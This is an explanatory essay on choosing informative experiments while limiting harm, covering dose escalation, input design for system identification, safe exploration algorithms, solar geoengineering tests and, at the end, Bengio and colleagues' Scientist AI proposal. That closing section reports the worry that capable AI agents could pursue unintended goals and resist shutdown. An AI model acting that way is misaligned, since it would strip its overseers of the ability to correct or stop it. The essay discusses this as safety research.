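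Choosing the starting dose also requires a judgement about unknown harm. In 2006, six volunteers in London became critically ill after their first dose of TGN1412, an antibody developed by the company TeGenero. They were the first group in the trial, and later groups would have received higher doses.

Escalation works best when harm grows gradually with the dose and appears before the next group is treated. It also slows learning, since low doses provide little information about the upper part of the curve. Sverdlov and colleagues suggest starting with a cautious rule and switching to an estimated optimal design once there are enough data. The doctors must then decide when to switch and what to do if the early data can't identify the curve. They must also decide which adverse effects to look for, because unrecorded harms don't affect the stopping rule or the estimated ceiling.

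## Driving a machine to learn how it responds

Doctors raise a dose in steps because they don't yet know which doses are dangerous. Engineers have the same difficulty with machines, but they can often disturb one machine thousands of times and measure its response each time. *System identification* means building a model from such measurements. An engineer varies the input of a *plant* (the machine or process she wants to control), records the output and fits a model that predicts the output from the input. Schoukens and Ljung (2019) trace the field's beginnings to the late 1950s in *Nonlinear System Identification*.

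If she opens a steam valve, the temperature downstream may keep rising for minutes, so each reading depends on several earlier valve settings. A simple model of this is

yₜ = g₀uₜ + g₁uₜ₋₁ + g₂uₜ₋₂ + … + noise,

where uₜ is the input at time t and yₜ the output, both measured from their normal values. The number g₀ is the immediate effect of one unit of input, g₁ is its effect one time step later, and so on. The engineer has to choose a whole signal u₁, …, uₙ instead of a few separate design points. Often there is an amplitude limit A, so that every sample must lie between −A and A.

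### Why the best signal uses only two levels

Suppose the model has a single unknown parameter. The information is then a quadratic function of the input samples. If the engineer fixes every sample except one and calls that one x, the information has the form

ax² + bx + c,

where a is positive if x affects the readings in a way that depends on the unknown parameter. A parabola that opens upwards is highest at one end of the range, so x should be A or −A. The same argument applies to every sample, so the best signal only ever jumps between the two limits.

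This also holds for the trace of the information matrix, which is a sum of such quadratics, and for the expected information gain about a single parameter in a linear model with Gaussian noise. It doesn't always hold when there are several parameters and the engineer uses D-, A- or E-optimality. Suppose the plant is at rest, the noise variance is 1 and she has time for two samples:

y₁ = g₀u₁ + noise,

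y₂ = g₀u₂ + g₁u₁ + noise.

Her estimate of g₀ has variance 1/u₁², and her estimate of g₁ has variance (1 + u₂²/u₁²)/u₁². A-optimality minimises the sum of these variances, so it sets u₁ to A or −A and u₂ to zero. A second pulse would only mix its own immediate effect with the delayed effect of the first. E-optimality also sets u₂ to zero. For D-optimality, u₂ makes no difference because the determinant of the information matrix is u₁⁴.

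Under each of these criteria, the best signal reaches the limit of the range at some point, since doubling every sample quadruples the information matrix. In long tests of this model, a signal that uses only the two levels A and −A is also close to the best under all three criteria. With unit noise, no diagonal entry of the matrix can exceed nA². A two-level signal with an irregular pattern of signs makes every diagonal entry nearly that large and the other entries nearly zero, and no other signal can do much better. The signs have to change because if she held the input at A throughout, she would learn the sum of g₀, g₁ and the rest, but very little about each one.

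The table compares three signals for the simplest plant, whose only unknown is the immediate effect g₀. The variance of the estimate is 1/(n × power), where the signal's *power* is the average of its square.

| Signal with peak A | Power | Samples needed for a variance of 0.01 if A = 1 | Peak needed with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level | A² | 100 | 1.00 |
| Sine wave | A²/2 | 200 | 1.41 |
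| Uniform random noise | A²/3 | 300 | 1.73 |

With the same peak, a sine wave therefore takes twice as long as a two-level signal, and uniform noise takes three times as long. The last column shows that even an engineer who wants to be gentle may prefer two levels, because they do the least damage for a given precision and duration if damage depends on the peak. A sine wave may be better if damage comes from sudden changes, as with a valve that wears each time it slams shut.

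### When to switch

An engineer using two levels still has to choose when to switch between them. Manchester (2010), in *Input Design for System Identification via Convex Relaxation*, notes that even with one unknown parameter, the problem of designing a signal of n samples can have 2ⁿ local optima. For 100 samples that is more than 10³⁰, far too many for a computer to compare.

He therefore solves an easier problem that allows a larger set of solutions, which gives an upper limit on the information any real signal can provide. With one parameter, the best real signal always achieves at least 2/π, or 64 per cent, of this limit. He then uses the easier problem's solution to generate random candidate signals, with every sample at one of the two amplitude limits, and keeps the best.

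Manchester states the same 64 per cent guarantee for D-, A- and E-optimality with several parameters, but the guarantee can fail. With three samples and three unknown effects g₀, g₁ and g₂, the cube root of the determinant can't exceed A² for any real signal. The easier problem gives an upper limit of at least 1.82A², so the best signal achieves at most 55 per cent of that limit. The limit is still valid, and an engineer can use it to judge a signal she has found.

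In Manchester's simulated example, a system with three unknown parameters receives 100 input samples between −1 and 1. The best of 50,000 candidate signals reaches 85 per cent of the upper limit on the score, so no signal could score more than about 18 per cent higher. He compares it with a standard pseudo-random two-level signal. Over 500 simulated tests of each, the standard deviation of one parameter's estimate is 0.789 with the pseudo-random signal and 0.0017 with his. Both signals are always at −1 or 1 and have the same power, so the improvement comes entirely from when they switch.

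Timing also affects how far the output moves. The system in this example naturally oscillates with a period of about 20 samples. A steady input of 1 eventually raises the output by 1, but an input that switches between −1 and 1 every ten samples reinforces the oscillation until the output swings between about −4 and 4. A limit on the input's amplitude can therefore allow a much larger disturbance at the output.

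### Plants with a curved response

Two levels are no longer enough if the response is curved. De Cock, Gevers and Schoukens (2016), in *D-Optimal Input Design for Nonlinear FIR-type Systems*, study a system in which each output is a cubic function of a weighted sum of the current and previous inputs. The input can take ten evenly spaced values from −1 to 1.

The D-optimal design consists of six pairs of consecutive inputs, each used equally often. Every pair includes −1 or 1, but four also include a value inside the range, either ±5/9 or ±1/3. No continuous signal contains exactly these pairs, so De Cock and colleagues also look for the best design of a type that a signal can reproduce. In that design, about three-quarters of the samples are at the limits and the rest are at ±1/3. The best of 1,000 random signals would need 2.3 times as many samples to reach the same determinant.

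Here the researchers knew that the response was cubic. Schoukens and Ljung consider the more common case where the engineer doesn't know the exact form of the model. They describe a vibration test on the wing of a fighter aircraft, where stronger shaking changed the wing's resonance frequency and damping because of friction and small gaps in the bolted connection between the wing and a missile. A model fitted only to strong shaking would be inaccurate for gentle shaking. Schoukens and Ljung recommend that the experiment cover the conditions in which the engineer will use the model. If the machine normally runs with small disturbances, the test should include small ones too, much as Box and Draper recommended moving runs inwards when a line might be the wrong model.

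The review *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) points out that neural networks often need large amounts of data, which are hard to collect from working plants, yet few researchers have studied how to choose inputs for these networks.

### What plant operators will accept

A factory usually keeps running during an identification test. Chemical engineers call a test *plant-friendly* if the operators can tolerate it, which usually means it is short, moves the valves gradually and keeps the product within specification. The designer turns these requirements into limits on the input, its rate of change and the output.

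Ebadat, Wahlberg and colleagues (2014), in *Applications Oriented Input Design in Time-Domain Through Cyclic Methods*, give an example in which the output is

yₜ = 10uₜ₋₁ − 9uₜ₋₂ + noise.

The input must stay within ±0.5 and the output within ±5. Holding the input at 0.5 produces an output of only 0.5, but jumping from −0.5 to 0.5 produces 9.5. After an input of −0.5, the next input can't exceed 0.05. A two-level signal can therefore switch freely only if its amplitude is 0.26 or less, about half the input limit. A signal that uses the full input range has to pass through values in between.

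Ebadat and colleagues apply the output limit to the output predicted without noise, which they calculate with the true parameters. An engineer has only estimates of those parameters, so she needs a margin for error. Ott, Kochenderfer and Boyd (2024), in *Informative Input Design for Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, include such a margin when they design inputs for a simulated F-16. They narrow the permitted range of quantities such as speed and roll angle by a multiple of each quantity's predicted standard deviation. But this prediction accounts only for random disturbances, not for errors in the estimated model, which are likely to be largest at the start of a test.

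In 100 simulated runs, Ott and colleagues' inputs led to more accurate models than random inputs or a set of sine waves designed without using the current model. One version of their method maximises the trace of the information matrix, which can concentrate all the information in one combination of parameters, as with the ten runs at one end of a line. The researchers report that this wasn't a problem in their tests, provided the initial data included reasonable movements of every control.

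### The smallest disturbance that is enough

The engineer still tries to get as much information as plant-friendly limits allow. In *least-costly identification*, she instead first decides how precise the model has to be, then looks for the least costly test that achieves this precision.

For a plant whose only unknown is g₀, with unit noise, n samples of a two-level signal of amplitude a give an estimate of g₀ with variance 1/(na²). An engineer who needs a variance of 0.01 must take 100 samples at amplitude 1, 400 at amplitude 0.5 or 10,000 at amplitude 0.1. If she has time for 400 samples, she can halve the disturbance by using amplitude 0.5. A selector that maximises information would run all 400 at amplitude 1 and reduce the variance to 0.0025, even if she had no use for the extra precision.

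The model's purpose can determine how precise its parameters need to be. Ebadat and colleagues want a model for an automatic controller, so they calculate how much worse the controller would perform with slightly wrong parameters. They then require the test to be informative enough to keep this loss below a chosen limit with 95 per cent probability. The engineer doesn't have to disturb the plant to precisely measure parameters that hardly affect the controller.

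The result also depends on what the experimenter counts as a cost. If the duration is fixed and the cost is the power of the input, the best test uses small disturbances. Ebadat and colleagues minimise duration instead. A shorter test needs more information from each sample, which pushes the signal back towards the limits. Their program stops once the model is good enough, but maximising information alone gives no reason to stop.

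### Finding the safe range during the experiment

The methods so far assume that the engineer knows which inputs and outputs are safe. *SafeOpt* is an algorithm for finding good settings when she knows only a few safe ones in advance. Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, describe its steps and develop a faster version, CoLSafe. Each experiment measures both how well a setting performs and how safe it is. The safety measure might be a robot's distance from an obstacle, which must stay above a threshold. CoLSafe proceeds as follows:

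1. It begins with a set of settings that the engineer already knows to be safe.
2. After each experiment, it calculates a *confidence interval* for the safety measure at each setting, meaning a range that should contain the true value with high probability.
3. It adds a new setting to the safe set if a nearby safe setting has enough margin. It takes the lowest plausible value of the safety measure at the known setting and subtracts the most that the measure could change on the way to the new one. The result must still be above the threshold.
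4. Within the safe set, it picks out the settings that might perform best and those that might allow the set to grow. It tests the one with the widest confidence interval.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the set stops growing and the remaining intervals are narrow enough.

To see how the range grows, suppose an engineer controls a motor with a dial that runs from 0 to 10, and the motor must not get hotter than 80°C. The true temperature at setting x is 30 + x². She doesn't know this formula, but she knows that the temperature rises by at most 20 degrees per unit on the dial and that her thermometer is accurate to within 2 degrees.

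At setting 0 the thermometer reads 30°C, so the motor is at most 32°C. Even if the temperature rose by 20 degrees per unit, it would not exceed 80°C at setting 2.4. There she reads about 36°C, so by the same reasoning she can go to 4.5. If each reading is accurate, the next limits are 5.9, 6.6 and 6.8. The range stops growing just below 6.93, short of the true limit of 7.07, because she must always allow for the thermometer's error.

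If she then uses the dial to measure the strength of a response, the most informative setting is still the highest one permitted. If the prior variance equals the noise variance, a reading at 6.93 gives 1.95 nats and one at the end of the dial gives 2.31, so staying within the safe range gives her 0.36 nats less. To find that range, she also had to take each new measurement at the edge of what she believed was safe.

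Baumann and colleagues tested CoLSafe and SafeOpt on the controller of a seven-joint robot arm, in simulation and on a real arm. The arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In simulation, CoLSafe's safe set had stopped growing by the 60th experiment, and the researchers conclude that CoLSafe explored much faster than SafeOpt. According to the review *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), engineers have also used SafeOpt and its variants on quadrotors, rotating drives and legged robots.

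### Seeking information within safety limits

SafeOpt searches for a setting that performs well and gathers information only as far as that helps the search. Other methods choose experiments for how informative they are, within safety limits.

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) measures how such limits affect learning by comparing the information gained with three safety thresholds and with none. The looser the threshold, the faster the program learned, because strict limits ruled out regions where the model was still very uncertain. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that a program can still finish exploring even if it takes only actions that are safe under its pessimistic estimates. After a finite number of samples, its uncertainty about the region it can safely explore falls below a chosen tolerance.

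A simple restriction is to let the selector act only by sending commands to a controller that already works. *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) warns that a robot trained directly to maximise Fisher information may behave erratically, so its method chooses a sequence of commands, such as walking speeds, for an existing controller. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026) takes the same approach so that the robot's trained behaviour doesn't change during data collection. The selector can still choose the most demanding commands available, but the controller determines how the joints move.

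Another approach is to check each proposed experiment before running it. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a drone with unknown air resistance and a racing car with unknown tyre grip. At each planning step, the program generates several informative manoeuvres, each with a backup plan. It rejects any that could break a safety limit or would exceed a budget for exploration, such as a limit on lost time. It then chooses the most informative of the rest, or continues with the previous plan if none is left.

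The earlier conference paper, *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2025), completely separates the search for information from the safety check. The program first looks for a highly informative, low-cost path without guarding against errors in the model. It then calculates all the paths the vehicle might actually take and rejects the proposed path if any of them would be unsafe.

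Most earlier methods add a weighted reward for information to the vehicle's main objective. Naveed and colleagues argue that such a reward can keep a vehicle exploring after further knowledge has stopped being useful. The budget prevents this, just as a precision target ends a least-costly test. The car's safety check relies on simulations with randomly sampled grip values, so it gives only a probability of safety.

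In *Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design*, Liu and Khosravi (2026) combine a penalised criterion with a safety limit. They minimise the cost of controlling the plant minus a weighted measure of information, while keeping the output safe with a set probability at each step. They lower the permitted risk as learning proceeds, because small risks add up over a long test. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of a violation, the chance of at least one in 100 steps would be 63 per cent. If the permitted risk is instead 1 per cent divided by the square of the step number, the total risk stays below 1.7 per cent however long the test lasts.

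### What the safety guarantee assumes

All these guarantees depend on assumptions that the engineer has to check separately. Baumann and colleagues state that without prior knowledge, she can't be confident that a first experiment is safe. They suggest finding one in a simulator or starting with settings that barely move the robot. Liu and Khosravi don't require a known safe experiment or informative initial data. Their program starts with a broad range of possible plant responses and acts cautiously until the data narrow it, but the true response has to lie within the initial range.

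The safety measure also has to change smoothly, and the engineer needs to know its maximum rate of change. A part that snaps without warning has no such maximum. If the engineer had assumed that the motor warms by at most 5 degrees per unit on the dial, her first step would have taken her from 0 to 9.6, where the temperature is 122°C.

Many versions of SafeOpt replace a known maximum rate of change with a Gaussian process, whose settings can also be wrong. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* cites a 2019 study in which badly chosen settings led to safety violations.

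In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) simulated a simple system and calculated intervals that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time. With one common type of Gaussian process, the intervals contained it only about 34 per cent of the time, although the average predictions were fairly accurate. Another type reached 74.5 per cent. The researchers propose widening the intervals until they cover at least 95 per cent of a separate set of data.

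Tonini and colleagues also apply their controller to a simulated system of three connected water tanks. If no input meets the safety condition, the controller can relax the condition for a penalty, and the guarantee holds only when it hasn't done so. They describe the controller as maximising information, but in the version they write out, the information term depends on the current state of the plant and not on the input being chosen, so it has no effect on the choice.

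Finally, the engineer has to measure the harm before she runs the next experiment. The thermometer on the motor doesn't measure wear in the bearings or noise in the building next door, so SafeOpt could raise the dial to 6.9 without exceeding 80°C and still ruin the bearings. She could add a sensor for each harm she can think of, or let a program predict the harm, in which case the guarantee is only as reliable as the predictions. Neither would stop the test in time if the damage appeared months later.

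## Testing solar geoengineering against natural variability

In a test on the climate, some effects would take decades to appear, and everyone on Earth would be exposed to them.

*Solar geoengineering*, or solar radiation modification, means cooling the planet by reflecting more sunlight into space. Most research concerns *stratospheric aerosol injection*, in which aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or another material into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, to form fine reflective particles. Sulphur particles stay there for 12 to 18 months, compared with days or weeks lower down (Roberts, 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*). Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet in the same way. In 1991, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and the planet cooled by about half a degree the next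 year.

Scientists measure such disturbances by their *radiative forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre (W/m²). Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 W/m². People, not a selector, proposed the tests discussed here, and other people objected to them.

### The argument that only full-scale use is a test

In 2010, the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that nobody can test stratospheric geoengineering without using it at full scale. A small trial can show whether a nozzle works and what the droplets do in their first minutes or hours. But to keep the planet cool, aircraft would have to keep injecting sulphur into air that already contains droplets. According to theory, the existing droplets would then grow larger and cool the planet less effectively. To measure how much less, experimenters need the full cloud, which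 they can't confine to one place.

The other obstacle is natural variability. Temperature and rainfall change from year to year without any intervention, and these changes hide the response to a small injection. The Kasatochi volcano released 1.5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 2008, and Sarychev released about 2 million in 2009. Neither had a measurable effect on the climate. Robock and colleagues concluded that a detectable response requires a large forcing for about a decade. They discuss injecting 5 million tonnes a year, the equivalent of one Pinatubo every four years. Simulations suggest that roughly this amount would offset global warming for the next few decades, so a test of that size would already be deployment.

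In simulations, this amount also reduces summer monsoon rainfall in Africa and Asia, which could affect the water and food supplies of more than two billion people. Injecting only over the Arctic weakens the same monsoons, because the cooling spreads as far south as 30°N. The experimenters also couldn't stop quickly, because the planet would then warm much faster than if the injections had never started, and the industries involved would lobby to continue. If a harvest failed during the test, it would be hard to tell whether the test had caused it.

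### How much a weaker test can measure

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, checked this claim with a UK Met Office climate model. They brightened and dimmed the model's sun in a smooth cycle to represent any method of reflecting sunlight. Twelve runs of 500 years each covered cycles of 2 to 64 years and changes in sunlight of up to 0.5, 1 or 2 per cent. Because they knew the cycle, they could pick out the part of the temperature and rainfall that rose and fell with it. They measured natural variability in runs with a constant sun.

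Their formula for the error of a test, as a fraction of the response it measures, is

relative error = 1 / (s u √N),

where u is the peak forcing in W/m², N is the length of the test in years, and s is the signal-to-noise ratio, scaled to one year at 1 W/m². As with the slope of a line, precision grows with the square of the amplitude. The table applies the formula to their values of s.

| Response | s | Years for 25% error at 1 W/m² | Years for 50% error at 1 W/m² | Forcing for 25% error in ten years, in W/m² |
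|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global temperature | 0.83 | 23 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Rainfall over land, worldwide | 0.66 | 37 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Temperature in India | 0.33 | 147 | 37 | 3.8 |
| Rainfall in India | 0.27 | 219 | 55 | 4.7 |

MacMynowski and colleagues round the figure for global temperature to about 20 years and say that accurate estimates would generally take several decades, even at 1 W/m². The last column supports Robock's position, because measuring the response of India's rainfall to within 25 per cent in ten years would take more forcing than cancelling a doubling of carbon dioxide.

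A much weaker test can still rule out extreme values of the climate response. MacMynowski and colleagues consider a ten-year test at 0.4 W/m², about a tenth of the forcing from a carbon dioxide doubling. The formula gives an error in the global temperature response equal to 95 per cent of the response itself. But the test would establish, with 90 per cent confidence, that the *transient climate response* is no more than 1.5°C above its estimated value. This is the temperature change around the time when a forcing that has grown steadily for 70 years reaches the level of a carbon dioxide doubling. If the estimate were 1.5°C, the upper bound would be 3°C, which was already the top of the range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered very likely in 2007. The test would therefore independently check that range, but wouldn't narrow it much.

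The dispute is largely about what a test has to achieve. Robock and colleagues want to know whether the side effects are acceptable, which depends on regional rainfall. MacMynowski and colleagues show that a weak test could reveal if the planet responds far too strongly. They don't answer the argument about growing droplets, because they changed the sunlight directly. They accept that a test large enough to detect globally is deployment at reduced scale, and they say it would be premature to begin one.

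Experimenters would also have to scale up the results of a weak test. Over more than two-thirds of the Earth's surface in the model, the local temperature response per W/m² at a forcing of 1.2 W/m² was within 25 per cent of the response per W/m² at four times that forcing. Rainfall responses agreed this closely over only about a third of the surface.

A weaker test can do more harm overall because it has to run longer. Measuring the effect on global temperature to within 25 per cent takes 23 years at 1 W/m² and 93 years at 0.5 W/m². If harm is proportional to the total material injected, the weaker test does about twice as much harm.

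Even full-scale use would leave some questions unanswered for years. In *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*, Petchetti and Visioni (2026) trained a program to recognise which of five injection patterns was in use from a year's temperature, rainfall and sea ice. In their simulations, every pattern held the planet at 1°C above pre-industrial levels, and the program became reliable only 8 to 14 years after injection began. In earlier work they cite, a program needed about five years to tell whether anyone was injecting at all. Global temperature was almost useless for telling the patterns apart, because the simulated injections are adjusted every year to keep it on target. One of the patterns was easier to recognise when it had to cool the planet more, so amplitude still helps at full scale.

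### Switching the injections on and off

MacMynowski and colleagues recommend a forcing that switches on and off, much like the two-level signals engineers use on machines. They do so because the climate also drifts. Suppose greenhouse gases warm the planet by 0.02°C a year, and an injection immediately cools it by 0.1°C. If the experimenters wait four years and then inject for four, the trend makes the second period 0.08°C warmer and the injection makes it 0.1°C cooler, so they observe a fall of only 0.02°C. They can correct for the trend, but if their estimate of it is wrong by a quarter, the error is as large as the fall they observed.

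Now suppose they inject in years 1, 2, 7 and 8 and pause in years 3 to 6. Both groups of years have the same average date, so a steady trend cancels out and the difference is the full 0.1°C.

The aerosol layer can't be switched on and off as cleanly as the model's sun, because the particles stay up after the aircraft stop. If the amount of particles decays exponentially with a lifetime of 12 months, injecting every other year makes the layer vary between 27 and 73 per cent of its full amount. With two years on and two years off, it varies between 12 and 88 per cent.

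MacMynowski and colleagues also count an on-off signal as equal to a sine wave with the same peak, which seems generous. A sine wave swings from −u to u, but injections that start from nothing can only switch between 0 and u. If the experimenters can't separate the constant part of this signal from other slow changes, the formula implies the test must last about twice as long.

Switching solar geoengineering on and off rapidly disturbs the monsoon more, per degree of cooling, than changing it gradually. The monsoon depends on the temperature difference between land and ocean, and land warms and cools faster than the ocean. In the model, India's rainfall response per degree of temperature response was about six times larger with a 2-year cycle than with a 64-year cycle.

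Part of the reason is that temperature doesn't have time to respond fully. Global temperature responds about 3.5 times as strongly to a slowly increasing forcing as to a four-year cycle of the same strength, while rainfall responds about as strongly to a four-year cycle as to longer ones. So a four-year test would produce the full change in rainfall but less than a third of the cooling.

For India's rainfall, the two-year cycle also has the best signal-to-noise ratio, because it disturbs the rainfall most. Selecting experiments only for their ability to detect a response there would therefore favor it. MacMynowski and colleagues advise against such short cycles because the results don't represent the effects of sustained use. Forcing that peaks in the northern summer also affects the monsoon more than forcing that peaks in winter.

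They also suggest a cycle long enough to avoid exciting El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years and affects weather far beyond that ocean. Blackstock, Battisti and colleagues (2009), in *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies*, warn that a forcing of 1 W/m² in the tropical Pacific might change the size of El Niño swings by as much as 100 per cent.

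### Detecting the reflected sunlight

Experimenters can check much sooner whether an injection reflects sunlight than whether it changes the climate. The Earth's *albedo*, the share of sunlight it reflects, is about 0.29. In *Detection limits of albedo changes induced by climate engineering*, Seidel, Feingold and colleagues (2014) added artificial increases to satellite measurements of albedo from 2000 to 2012 and applied a standard statistical test. They define the detection limit as the smallest increase that the test finds at least 95 per cent of the time.

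Given five years of earlier measurements, satellites could detect an abrupt, year-long increase in the planet's albedo if it were at least 0.002, which corresponds to a forcing of about 0.7 W/m². They could therefore confirm within a year that a 1 W/m² test was reflecting sunlight, about two decades before the experimenters knew its effect on global temperature to within 25 per cent. The proposed 0.4 W/m² test would raise albedo by about 0.001, too little to detect reliably in its first year.

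Abrupt increases are also easier to detect than gradual ones, partly because they reflect more sunlight in total over the same period. Regional tests need much larger changes in albedo, especially if they are short:

| Where the albedo rises | Detection limit, one-year test | Detection limit, three-month test |
|---|---|---|
| Equatorial belt, 5°S to 5°N | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| One-degree square, central equatorial Pacific | 0.01 | 0.05 |
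| One-degree squares, subtropical Pacific | 0.04 to 0.05 | 0.2 |

Pinatubo raised the albedo of the equatorial belt by about 0.01, and a three-month test there would have to be three times as strong to be detectable. Some researchers have proposed brightening low clouds over the subtropical Pacific. Simulations of ship exhaust, which brightens clouds in a similar way, show albedo increases of about 0.08, or 0.02 where the air is already polluted. Neither increase would probably be detectable in a three-month test.

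Here, a test a quarter as long needs three to five times the albedo change, rather than the doubling expected from the square-root rule, which accounts only for averaging.

A regional test can be extreme locally but negligible elsewhere. Raising the albedo of a one-degree square by 0.04 changes the global average albedo by about a millionth. Most of the world is safe from such a test, but the experimenters learn almost nothing about how the global climate would respond.

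### Small experiments and their governance

Most planned outdoor experiments are *process experiments*, which study how particles form, grow and spread. They don't need a climate response. Roberts reports that scientists still disagree by a factor of two about basic aerosol physics, the sort of question these experiments could help settle.

POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a 2026 briefing for the UK Parliament, describes small releases as one kilogram to one ton of material and intermediate ones as up to 1,000 tonnes. The Kasatochi eruption released 1,500 times that upper limit without a measurable effect on the climate. So even an intermediate experiment can't test the climate's response, though it could have local effects.

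Few releases have taken place. According to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*, researchers in Russia and the UK have completed two small aerosol experiments since 2008, while universities cancelled others in the UK and Sweden after public opposition. Make Sunsets, a Californian company that sells "cooling credits", says it has released 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide. Mexico responded to its launches with a ban. Another company, Stardust Solutions, has raised $60 million.

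The largest public programme in these accounts is British. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*, ARIA, a UK government research agency, is funding 26 projects with £57 million between 2026 and 2029. Five of them are small outdoor experiments, according to POST. The UK government supports the research but opposes deployment.

No binding international framework deals specifically with this research. *Differentiating Solar Radiation Modification Field Experiments* (2026) criticises rules that divide experiments only into small and large, because many plausible experiments fall in between and are technically feasible but likely to cross regulatory thresholds. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences reports that Tennessee and Florida have banned deployment, and that many other US states have considered bans on research or deployment.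 India, whose rainfall is a central concern in these tests, now has a working group on risks and governance at the government think tank NITI Aayog, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)*.

Church (2026), in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, reports that the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment in April 2026. In May, the UN Environment Programme concluded that the science doesn't support solar geoengineering as a viable climate solution. It also said that small outdoor experiments can reveal little, but still called for more research. Church, who campaigns against geoengineering, instead sees the limits of such experiments as a reason to ban the technology. Like Robock and colleagues, she argues that only prolonged, large-scale use could test the effects.

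### Effects that appear too late

Switching the forcing removes slow trends from the comparison, but it also hides slow responses. A simple model of the planet's temperature shows why:

C dT/dt = F − λT.

Here T is the temperature change, F the forcing, C the planet's heat capacity and λ the extra heat it loses to space for each degree of warming. Under a constant forcing, T approaches F/λ, with a time constant of C/λ. If the forcing instead swings between −F and F in a smooth cycle of P years, the peak temperature change is

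F / √(λ² + (2πC/P)²).

When P is much shorter than the time constant, λ hardly affects the result. If two planets have the same heat capacity but time constants of 10 and 20 years, sustained forcing eventually changes the second planet's temperature by twice as much as the first's. In a test with a four-year cycle, their temperature swings differ by only 0.15 per cent. With the signal-to-noise ratio from the Met Office model, a test at 1 W/m² would have to run for more than half a million years to reduce the error to that size.

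A short test on the real climate would reveal more than this because parts of the climate respond quickly. MacMynowski and colleagues expect such a test to include the effects of clouds, water vapour, snow and sea ice, which account for much of the uncertainty about warming this century. It would miss changes in ocean circulation and other feedbacks that take decades to develop.

When an effect follows the forcing within a few years, experimenters can use a weaker forcing by running the experiment longer, with each halving of the forcing requiring four times the duration. Slow effects require sustained forcing. An effect with a time constant of 200 years reaches only 5 per cent of its final size in the first decade of constant forcing. To see a change as large as the final one within ten years, experimenters would have to make the forcing about 20 times stronger, and they would still have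 to assume that the response stays proportional to the forcing.

Waiting is also risky. Blackstock and colleagues warn that a steady, global intervention may have to run for years or decades before anyone can attribute some changes to it. By then, it may already have committed the climate to a much larger delayed response.

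## Scientist AI and experiments chosen for a predictor without goals

People would debate a large climate experiment publicly before anyone ran it. That debate may not happen in a laboratory where a program proposes experiments and robots carry them out, and a criterion based only on information doesn't count harm against an experiment.

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would suggest informative experiments but leave people to run them. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, offer it as an alternative to AI agents, which act in the world to achieve goals. They worry that a capable agent could pursue a goal nobody intended and resist shutdown, because it can't achieve the goal once it is switched off.

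Scientist AI would explain data and answer questions instead. A *world model* generates theories that could explain the data, and an *inference machine* uses them to estimate the probability of any answer to a question. A theory's weight depends on how well it fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit of description halves its prior probability. The inference machine averages over all the theories. If two theories are equally likely, and one implies that a compound is toxic while the other implies that it is safe, the system should put the probability of toxicity at 50 per cent.

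Bengio and his co-authors argue that an AI system poses this kind of danger only if it has intelligence, the ability to act, and preferences about what happens in the world. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could act only by reporting probabilities, and its designers aim to train it without preferences.

### How the system would choose experiments

The research process in the 2025 paper is a cycle:

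1. Scientist AI works out from the existing data how likely each theory is.
2. It proposes experiments that should help to distinguish between the theories.
3. People perform or simulate the experiments.
4. They add the results to the data, and the cycle starts again.

The criterion in step 2 is expected information gain about which theory is correct. Since a program can't list every possible experiment, Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to propose candidates. A second network, trained on simulated outcomes drawn from different theories, would estimate how informative each candidate is.

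The generator samples experiments at random, with a probability that increases with information gain, so it chooses extreme interventions less often than a selector that always picks the most informative experiment. On the dial from −10 to 10, with s = 1, that selector always chooses an end. If the probability of a setting is instead proportional to its information gain, only 15.5 per cent of sampled experiments are beyond 9 in either direction, compared with 10 per cent for settings chosen uniformly at random. The share depends on how steeply the probability rises with information gain, which the Scientist AI proposal doesn't specify. If each extra nat of gain makes a setting 55 times as likely, about 40 per cent are beyond 9.

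The criterion has no term for an experiment's side effects. Bengio and colleagues deal with those separately, by leaving the experiments to people and using Scientist AI as a *guardrail* against dangerous or unethical proposals. The guardrail estimates the probability that an action would violate at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold.

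### A version that seeks no new knowledge

In March 2026 LawZero, Bengio's non-profit research organisation, published a shorter and less technical account, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues). It describes an estimator that only gives probabilities and a generator that produces hypotheses and arguments. The generator can do only what the estimator approves. During training, the estimator gets no feedback about its predictions' effects in the world, so it can't learn to favour some effects over others.

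They acknowledge that "scientifically illuminating real-world experiments can be harmful". They answer that the system doesn't perform experiments or seek knowledge beyond what it can work out from past data. If two theories fit the data equally well, the system averages their predictions and doesn't look for an experiment to decide between them. They add that a user would have no way to give it a drive to seek more knowledge.

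This design is more restrictive than the 2025 one, which includes a network trained to propose informative experiments. The 2026 account describes no such network. The two designs may be compatible if the network is a separate tool that uses the estimator's predictions, but Fornasiere and colleagues don't discuss this.

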